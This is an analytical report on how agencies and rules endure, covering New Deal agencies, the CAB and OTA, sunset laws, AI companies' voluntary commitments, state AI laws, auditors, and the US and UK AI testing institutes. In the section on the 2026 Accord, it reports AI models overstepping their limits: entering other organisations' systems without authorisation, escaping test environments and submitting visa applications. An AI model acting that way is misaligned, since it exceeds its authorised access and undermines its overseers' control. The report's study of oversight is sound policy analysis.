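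Independence had a mixed effect. In later work, Lewis found that agencies lived longer if they stood outside existing departments, had heads with fixed terms and limited how many appointees could come from one party. Among the New Deal organisations, however, independence raised the risk of closure at first and lowered it only after about five and a half years. This is plausibly because a new body outside any department has no cabinet member to defend it, and its distance from the president becomes an advantage once it has found allies of its own.

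Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the post-war data and found that an agency's risk of closure rises at first and peaks about five years after its founding. The theory of increasing returns might suggest instead that the risk falls steadily with age. Carpenter and Lewis argue that closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait to learn whether it works. This would also explain why closures are rarer when the budget deficit is high, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. If the pattern holds, agencies founded in 2023 will be at greatest risk around 2028.

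### An airline regulator, an advisory office and a safety committee

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which routes US airlines could fly and what they could charge, under a system that Congress created in 1938. Continental Airlines spent eight years seeking permission to fly between Denver and San Diego, and eventually sued. The CAB did not last, although it had almost everything that should have helped it survive, including a statute, independence, forty years of practice and an industry organised around its decisions.

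*Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (Navasarkian, 2022) describes how Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1975 and concluded that more competition would lower fares. The same year, the board let small charter airlines compete with the regulated carriers and allowed American Airlines to discount fares by up to 45%. The trials went well, so Congress had unusually clear evidence that looser regulation worked before it voted.

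The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers in stages and set a date for its closure. Its staff fell from 850 to about 325 before the board shut on 31 December 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airline deregulation is sending CAB, the US regulator, to the scrap heap*. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety.

Even with six years' notice, Congress nearly left no agency responsible for some of the board's work. GAO's *Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) warned that moving the board's remaining duties to other agencies would require new legislation. A later GAO report, *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption*, found that some consumer rules might stay in force with no agency able to enforce them. Congress did not give these duties to the Department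 of Transportation until the autumn of 1984. United Airlines had wanted Congress to divide them between two agencies to make it harder to regulate the industry again. Moe saw the same kind of deliberate entrenchment in the design of agencies.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) ended much more abruptly. Congress created it in 1972 to advise its members on the likely effects of new technologies. With about 200 people, it produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in 23 years, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and stopped funding the office the next year. They said this would save money, but Carpenter and Lewis write that many of them resented the OTA's move into subjects such as health care, which they thought were outside its original remit.

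The OTA's founding statute did not protect it, because its opponents could close the office by ending its funding without repealing the law, which is still on the books. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate*, which compares attempts to close four agencies including the CAB and the OTA, argues that a strong network of outside supporters helps an agency resist closure. The OTA gave out no licences or benefits, so few people outside Congress and the research world had much to lose if it closed.

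The GAO, Congress's audit office, later took up some of the OTA's work. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 technology assessments by the GAO from 2002 to 2019. In 2019 the GAO opened a dedicated office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The GAO's work made the OTA harder to restore. When Congress commissioned a study of its need for scientific advice, Sargent notes, the reviewers did not evaluate reviving the OTA because the GAO had already built up this capacity.

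The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee lasted far longer than the OTA, although it had neither a statute nor independence. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until the dangers were better understood. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up the committee that October. Scientists agreed on the outline of a safety system at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines that matched laboratory precautions to the risk of the experiment. The guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH money, and several bills to regulate the research failed in Congress.

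The accidents people had feared did not happen. From 1978 NIH relaxed the guidelines in steps and left more decisions to biosafety committees at research institutions. The national committee then took on a new job, reviewing proposals to insert genes into human patients, which is a clear case of conversion. Gene therapy became more familiar, and the FDA was already reviewing the same trials. NIH gave up its power to approve individual trials in 1997 and ended the committee's review of them in 2019, when it renamed the committee and asked it to advise on new biotechnologies more generally.

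A voluntary pause among scientists had led to 45 years of oversight. The link to research funding gave institutions a reason to comply. Because NIH had written the rules itself and graded them by risk, it could relax them for one kind of experiment at a time as evidence came in, without waiting for Congress.

### Sunset clauses and compulsory reviews

An ordinary law stays in force until a majority repeals it. A sunset clause reverses this by making a law or agency expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so opponents can end it just by blocking renewal. A compulsory review is weaker because the law or agency continues if nobody acts on the findings.

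American states have combined expiry dates for agencies with regular reviews. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 states had such laws by 1982, according to Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982). The Mercatus Center describes a typical system, in which each agency comes up for renewal every four to twelve years and legislative staff or state auditors review it first. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted these laws, concluded that they had improved legislators' ability to oversee agencies. However, the reviews take a lot of work, and Alabama's legislature scheduled more than it could seriously carry out.

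Sunset laws can end regulation that an organised industry wants to keep. In 1980 Florida let its trucking regulation expire after a long review, despite lobbying by the Florida Trucking Association, according to a document in the Alaska Legislature's files. The sunset law may not have been the only cause, since Congress loosened federal trucking regulation the same year. Members of Congress have proposed a general sunset law for federal agencies many times since 1975, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* records, but Congress has never enacted one.

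Of the 63 New Deal organisations, 11 had a sunset clause or a fixed budget. These 11 lasted 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the others, but the limits had no statistically significant effect once Boin and colleagues controlled for other differences. Eleven cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Boin and colleagues suggest that a deadline may even help an agency, because opponents see no need to attack an agency that is about to expire, and its staff have a strong reason to prove their worth.

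In Lewis's data, by contrast, temporary agencies were more than three times as likely as others to end in a given year. These agencies had a limited job, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation's task of selling off the assets of failed savings banks. The difference suggests that a deadline works better when the task has a natural end. When the task continues and an industry depends on the arrangement, renewal can become routine, as it did for the Price-Anderson Act's insurance scheme for nuclear reactors.

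## Voluntary commitments by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would test, protect and report on their most powerful models. They said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has still not passed such regulations for frontier models. Instead, governments have asked companies for promises three more times: at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, in a presidential order of June 2026, and in an agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

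None of the four promises carries a legal penalty, so they could shape AI oversight for decades only indirectly, for example if legislators copied them into law or other people came to depend on them.

| Instrument | Companies | Main promises | If a company breaks a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | No penalty, and nobody assigned to check |
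| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and stop if risks stay above them | No penalty |
| Preview order, June 2026 | Any developer that chooses to take part | Give the government early access to the most capable models | No penalty, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | No penalty |

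### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to share safety information with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. They also promised to reward people who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and could not do. The last two promises, to research risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as climate change, were much less specific.

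The July text covered models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Such wording lets a rule's scope change as technology improves. If "current" means July 2023, the promises now cover many ordinary models, and if it means the day of release, they cover only a model more powerful than all others. The September text applied instead to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, which made more sense for companies behind the leaders.

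President Trump later rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments. Their survival is weak evidence of durability, since opponents have little reason to attack a promise that nobody enforces.

The Seoul commitments were narrower and more specific. Twenty companies signed, including the Chinese firms MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main clauses. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment, set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and say in advance what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

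A company sets all this out in a frontier AI safety framework, a published document built largely from if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that the Seoul text drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The governments in Seoul were therefore spreading a practice that leading companies had started to the rest of the industry.

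### Government previews of new models

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

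The White House had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. The original version had a 90-day review window, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A much longer preview was therefore still possible less than two weeks before the signing. The final text states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. That clause limits what agencies can do under this order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could issue a different order.

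Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that companies would meet to discuss it the next day, but gave no details. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a company has agreed to or whether it has kept its word, and they cannot easily build their own rules and procedures around the framework.

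The government's own investment may matter more. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but says it creates "significant institutional architecture," including the classified tests. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Both are law firms' forecasts for clients, but they are plausible because a later Congress that wanted compulsory testing would already have the tests and testers.

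### The Accord's four layers

By September 2026 several developers had admitted losing control of models during tests. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had been among the first to sign voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

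Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
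2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they have found.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

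The companies soon faced pressure beyond moral obligation. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the first action by the administration's AI task force after the signing followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that depends on the government for contracts or goodwill might take such a warning seriously even without a fine. But this pressure depends on who is in office, and another administration could drop it without amending anything.

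The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out that timetable.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
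| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord |
| No date | Complete the first external audit |
| No date | Put the full set of controls into practice |

The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls must cover "critical areas", but Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined these. A company could therefore meet every deadline by the end of January without an outsider having tested any of its controls.

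### What companies did about their promises

The most detailed evidence on compliance concerns the first set of promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. Each of the 16 companies scored a point on an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

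The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This implies that the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over half. Some of the companies that scored zero had less to protect because they mostly do not develop their own models.

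A low score may also mean that a company did something without disclosing it. Only one of the eight promises committed companies to public reporting, and a firm has good reason not to describe how it guards its most valuable files. A high score may reflect things a company was already doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is highly uncertain from public information, and they criticise the White House for creating no way to monitor it. Their figures are strong evidence that the public could not verify the promises, but weaker evidence that companies broke them.

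The record since Seoul is more mixed. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, and by late 2025 eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese firms, had not published one. But *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year. Some of the frameworks also affected what companies told the public. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

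*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed how much 12 companies commit to in their frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Much of the wording was so vague that a reader could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. The scores cover the written commitments rather than the companies' conduct, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score badly.

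The six companies with the highest scores on the 2023 promises were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. They are also among the largest AI developers, so the Forum may not have caused their higher scores. But it may outlast the texts that companies signed. Creating or joining a body for sharing safety information was one of the 2023 promises, and the task force now plans to use the Forum to communicate with the Accord's signatories. This fits Pierson's account of collective action.

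### Whether promises replace law or become its draft

One view is that voluntary commitments pre-empt law, because politicians can point to them as proof of action, the public loses interest, and companies avoid stricter rules. AT&T's 1913 letter had this effect for a time. The rival view is that commitments become a draft for law, because legislators who need a text quickly will use one that companies have already accepted.

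Events in Washington in 2026 seem to support the first view. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as making self-regulation the government's response to a series of alarming safety failures. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

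It is hard to tell what would have happened without the Accord. Trump had resisted new AI safety rules before any company signed it, so he would probably have opposed them anyway. The promises of 2023 are a better test, because the Biden administration was willing to regulate. About three months after obtaining them, it issued an executive order with some binding requirements, so the promises had not satisfied demand for action even within that White House.

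The states provide the best evidence for the second view, and they also came close to passing stricter laws of a different kind. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The bill was a near miss by Capoccia and Kelemen's standards. Newsom did not argue that the companies' promises had made a law unnecessary.

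Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first state law of its kind to address potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls it an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into accountability the state can enforce.

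New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the text much closer to SB 53.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
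| Safety framework | Companies promise to publish one | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Much the same as California |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own and must explain how | Much the same as California |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | No separate duty to stop | No separate duty to stop |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty to report | Report to the state, normally within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours |
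| Largest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 leaves out the most important voluntary commitment, the promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate. The law requires a company to explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities and reviews its safeguards before deployment, but it does not specify what the company must do if the safeguards fall short. A company can still be bound by a promise to stop if it includes one in its framework, because the law requires companies to follow their frameworks. However, the company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 also omits the 2023 promises on AI-generated content, bias and privacy, though other California laws address some of these subjects.

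The states added legal force, incident reporting and, in California, whistleblower protection. SB 53 also requires companies to explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights, the area in which they had disclosed least. New York created an oversight office within its financial regulator. Judging by Lewis's figures on agency survival, an office with its own staff and a statutory basis is much more likely to last than a voluntary commitment.

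Neither state wrote the safety standards itself, which is the clearest way the laws follow the voluntary commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), who support the law, partly agree, writing in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They defend the general approach because, they argue, legislators know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, and disclosure will produce the evidence for better ones.

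They also expect California's first choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports to shape its management of AI risk for years. Illinois has already adopted a similar approach, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies on company frameworks. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A bipartisan draft bill released the same week would temporarily override certain state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026). If Congress followed OpenAI's plan, company frameworks, which a few companies invented in 2023, would have reached federal law by way of a summit and several state legislatures.

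Both predictions are therefore partly right. Companies' promises did not prevent legislation, but they supplied the text for laws milder than the bills they replaced, which gave both governors an alternative to sign. It is harder to show that the promises caused the stricter bills to fail, because companies also lobbied against those bills and both governors had other reasons to want a lighter law.

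### How a first standard keeps or loses its lead

In 2022, before any of these promises existed, Auld, Casovan and colleagues studied private standards for AI ethics and described three pathways. Under "oppose and fend off", private groups write standards to keep governments out. Under "engage and push", they work with governments and try to get their standards into public policy. Under "lead and inspire", they try to change what people expect of the technology. The first two pathways closely match the rival predictions about company promises.

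Auld and colleagues judged that AI ethics was mostly following "engage and push", which could benefit the earliest standards through path dependence. Two of them worked at the Responsible AI Institute, which develops AI standards and certification, so they had a professional interest in which standards prevailed. Safety frameworks have since followed much the same course. After governments endorsed the format in Seoul, companies without a framework could copy an existing one, and legislators could require one without designing the format themselves.

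They also identified three things that could unsettle an early standard. The first is a shift in what people want governed. The 2023 promises ranged from bias to climate change, while the 2026 Accord concentrates on controlling models and preventing a few severe kinds of harm. The second is a focusing event, such as an accident that draws attention to a gap. The hacking incidents of 2026 led to a pact about audits and boards, although nearly all its signatories already had safety frameworks. The third is localisation, in which places adapt a standard to their own needs. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting incidents.

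So far these pressures have added requirements without removing the framework, a pattern known as layering. The frameworks' contents look much less secure than the format, because a state can for decades require every large developer to have a framework while companies rewrite their thresholds every year.

### Auditors as a constituency

The Accord's third layer could create a group with a stake in keeping it. Until now, voluntary commitments have mostly benefited the companies that made them. An external auditor will have to hire specialists, develop methods and train staff, and will lose some of that investment if companies stop commissioning audits. Insurers and business customers may also start asking for audit reports, which would give companies a commercial reason to continue even if the White House loses interest. This is how American drug companies came to build departments around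 the FDA's procedures.

Audit firms began arguing for auditing standards before AI companies had to hire auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord has a serious gap because it does not say who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells the kind of accredited AI assessments she recommends. Her proposals would probably improve audits, and they would also favour established firms that already have accreditation. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary that the site files under the audit firm A-LIGN, openly acknowledges the commercial benefit, saying that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

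Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA (the American accountants' professional body) and AIUC (which certifies AI agents). It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. Repeating the tests can catch problems that appear when a developer updates its model, and it also gives the assessors a steady income.

Auditors would have even more reason to support a law than a promise, since a legal requirement would guarantee them clients. Under SB 53, companies must explain how they use outside assessors but do not have to commission an audit. Companies have instead promised the president a looser version of the yearly audit that California would have required under SB 1047. If legislators draw on the Accord for their next draft, the audit industry will probably encourage them.

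That would not necessarily make the audits strict. The client chooses and pays the auditor, and can agree on a narrow scope or hire someone else next time. Desai herself gives the example of a firm that assesses controls it helped to design. Auditors as a group gain when audits continue, but a single auditor may lose business by reporting bad news. Auditors could therefore defend the audit requirement effectively while resisting rules that would make audits harder to pass.

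The constituency may also stay small, because six companies are not many clients and large audit firms earn most of their money elsewhere. The Accord allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so companies could turn to research groups that test models but have no accounting business to protect. Governments also have their own testers, whose work could compete with private audits or give auditors results to rely on.

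## Where the United States and Britain placed their AI testing institutes

On 1 November 2023, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. The next day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched Britain's AI Safety Institute at Bletchley Park, at the end of the first international summit on AI safety. Both were government bodies meant to test the most capable models, preferably before release, and to develop better ways of testing them. Neither had a founding statute or any power to make a company cooperate.

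The American institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency inside the Commerce Department, while the British one grew out of a task force that reported to the prime minister. By late 2026 the British institute had several times as much money and staff, and the American one had changed its name twice and lost two directors in three months. Where the institutes were placed may not explain these differences, because the two governments also gave them very different amounts of money and attention from the start.

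### The homes that each government passed over

NIST studies measurement and helps companies agree on voluntary standards, but it does not regulate industry. In January 2023 it published a framework for managing the risks of AI. The Commerce Department could add an institute to NIST without asking Congress, and a company had little to fear from showing an unreleased model to an agency that could not fine it.

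The administration could have put the American institute elsewhere. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories with supercomputers and staff cleared to work on nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency had announced an AI Security Center that September. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested to a Senate committee in May that Congress create a new agency to license powerful models, which would have required a law and probably taken years. Little of the administration's internal discussion is public, so outsiders can't tell how seriously officials weighed these options. By Capoccia and Kelemen's standard, the placing of the American institute is therefore only a possible critical juncture.

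The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". His government had already announced the task force that April, with £100 million in funding. The government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, to chair it. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining.

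Sunak could instead have given the work to existing regulators, which his government had just made responsible for AI in their own fields. Other plausible choices were the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A new unit let him recruit quickly from AI companies and gave him something to announce at his summit. The unit, now called the AI Security Institute, is formally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but says it was designed to work like a start-up within government.

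### The American centre under three names

The American institute began with little money. In March 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release, and later that year it and the British institute jointly tested models from both companies. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would have established the American institute in law, but Congress did not pass it.

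The institute was therefore vulnerable to closure when President Trump took office in January 2025. It had not been established by statute, the new president came from the other party, and his party controlled both houses of Congress. In Lewis's figures on agency survival, each of these conditions raises the risk of closure. On his first day, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

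The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new purpose and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CIO Dive, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards, however, had always been voluntary. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

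Lutnick's change to the institute was a clear case of conversion, as Mahoney and Thelen's theory predicts for an office of this kind. He needed no vote and kept most of what he had inherited. Industry support may have given him a reason to keep it. The new centre tests models on request and cannot punish anyone, so companies have little reason to oppose it. Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, welcomed it, and the council also urged the administration to work with Congress to give it enough resources.

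The second renaming came after President Trump adopted the term "Super Intelligence", and by October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follows the one Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

| Name | In use | Main tasks |
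|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Test advanced models and write guidance on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights |
| CAISI | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Act as industry's main contact for testing, look for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assess foreign models |
| CAISSI | Since autumn 2026 | Almost the same as CAISI |

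Besides testing, the centre's current tasks include representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure that the United States dominates international standards. The office that examines American models for dangers is therefore also supposed to help their makers in foreign markets. This conflict is much weaker than the one created by the Atomic Energy Commission's double mandate, since the centre licenses nothing, but it could make officials reluctant to publish bad news about an American model.

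The centre's access agreements with companies survived its first change of name, and their number grew under the second administration. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Counting Anthropic and OpenAI, five leading developers now had agreements. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's July 2026 overview, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. There is no sign that the department cancelled the agreements.

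### Directors, publications and the White House in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but the appointment lasted only four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in another direction, and Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still completing his entry paperwork. On either account, officials above NIST reversed the appointment of a technical specialist.

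His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre, a department spokesperson told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nobody has publicly given a reason for Fall's departure, so it is weaker evidence of political pressure than the removal of Burns.

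In June, between these two departures, the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's published work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe models. He asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd addressed the letter to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, and only sent a copy to Lutnick, who was nominally in charge of the centre.

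The halt was not quite complete. The centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after The Wall Street Journal reported the new restrictions. The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models. Withholding some results is also defensible, because a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack may help attackers. But an office that can't compel anyone has to rely on persuasion, and customers, legislators and rival laboratories are hard to persuade with findings they can't read. The FDA gained power as it built a reputation that outsiders could judge from its decisions, and the American centre has lost much of its opportunity to build such a reputation.

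The same month, the presidential order on government previews of new models assigned the development of classified cyber tests to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The centre's list of tasks covers only "unclassified evaluations". The centre formally kept its role while some of the most sensitive testing went to other bodies, a form of layering that can leave an older body with less to do. The centre also had little say when the government put export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, though Transformer reports that the centre's staff had apparently tested one of them only days earlier.

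In October a White House official told the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were being made. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated the report, though Reuters could not reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. It also cited a Commerce official who said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

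In an Associated Press investigation published on 8 November, two former officials said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), which carries the investigation, reports that critics worry political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. All these accounts rest on anonymous officials, although they agree on the main point. An informal arrangement is also harder for Congress to supervise than a formal transfer, because there is no order or budget line to question.

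### The British institute

The British institute went through a change of government before the American one did. Sunak lost the election of July 2024, and the new Labour government kept the institute he had created. His personal connection to it could have made it a target, but Labour had campaigned on stricter regulation of the most powerful models and had no reason to close the one body that tested them.

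In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not freedom of speech or bias. Ministers also created a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal uses of AI. Less than four months later, the United States dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name. Because the two institutes were placed so differently, the political mood probably explains the name changes better than placement does. Leaders had begun to talk much more about growth and national rivalry, and neither country signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit that February.

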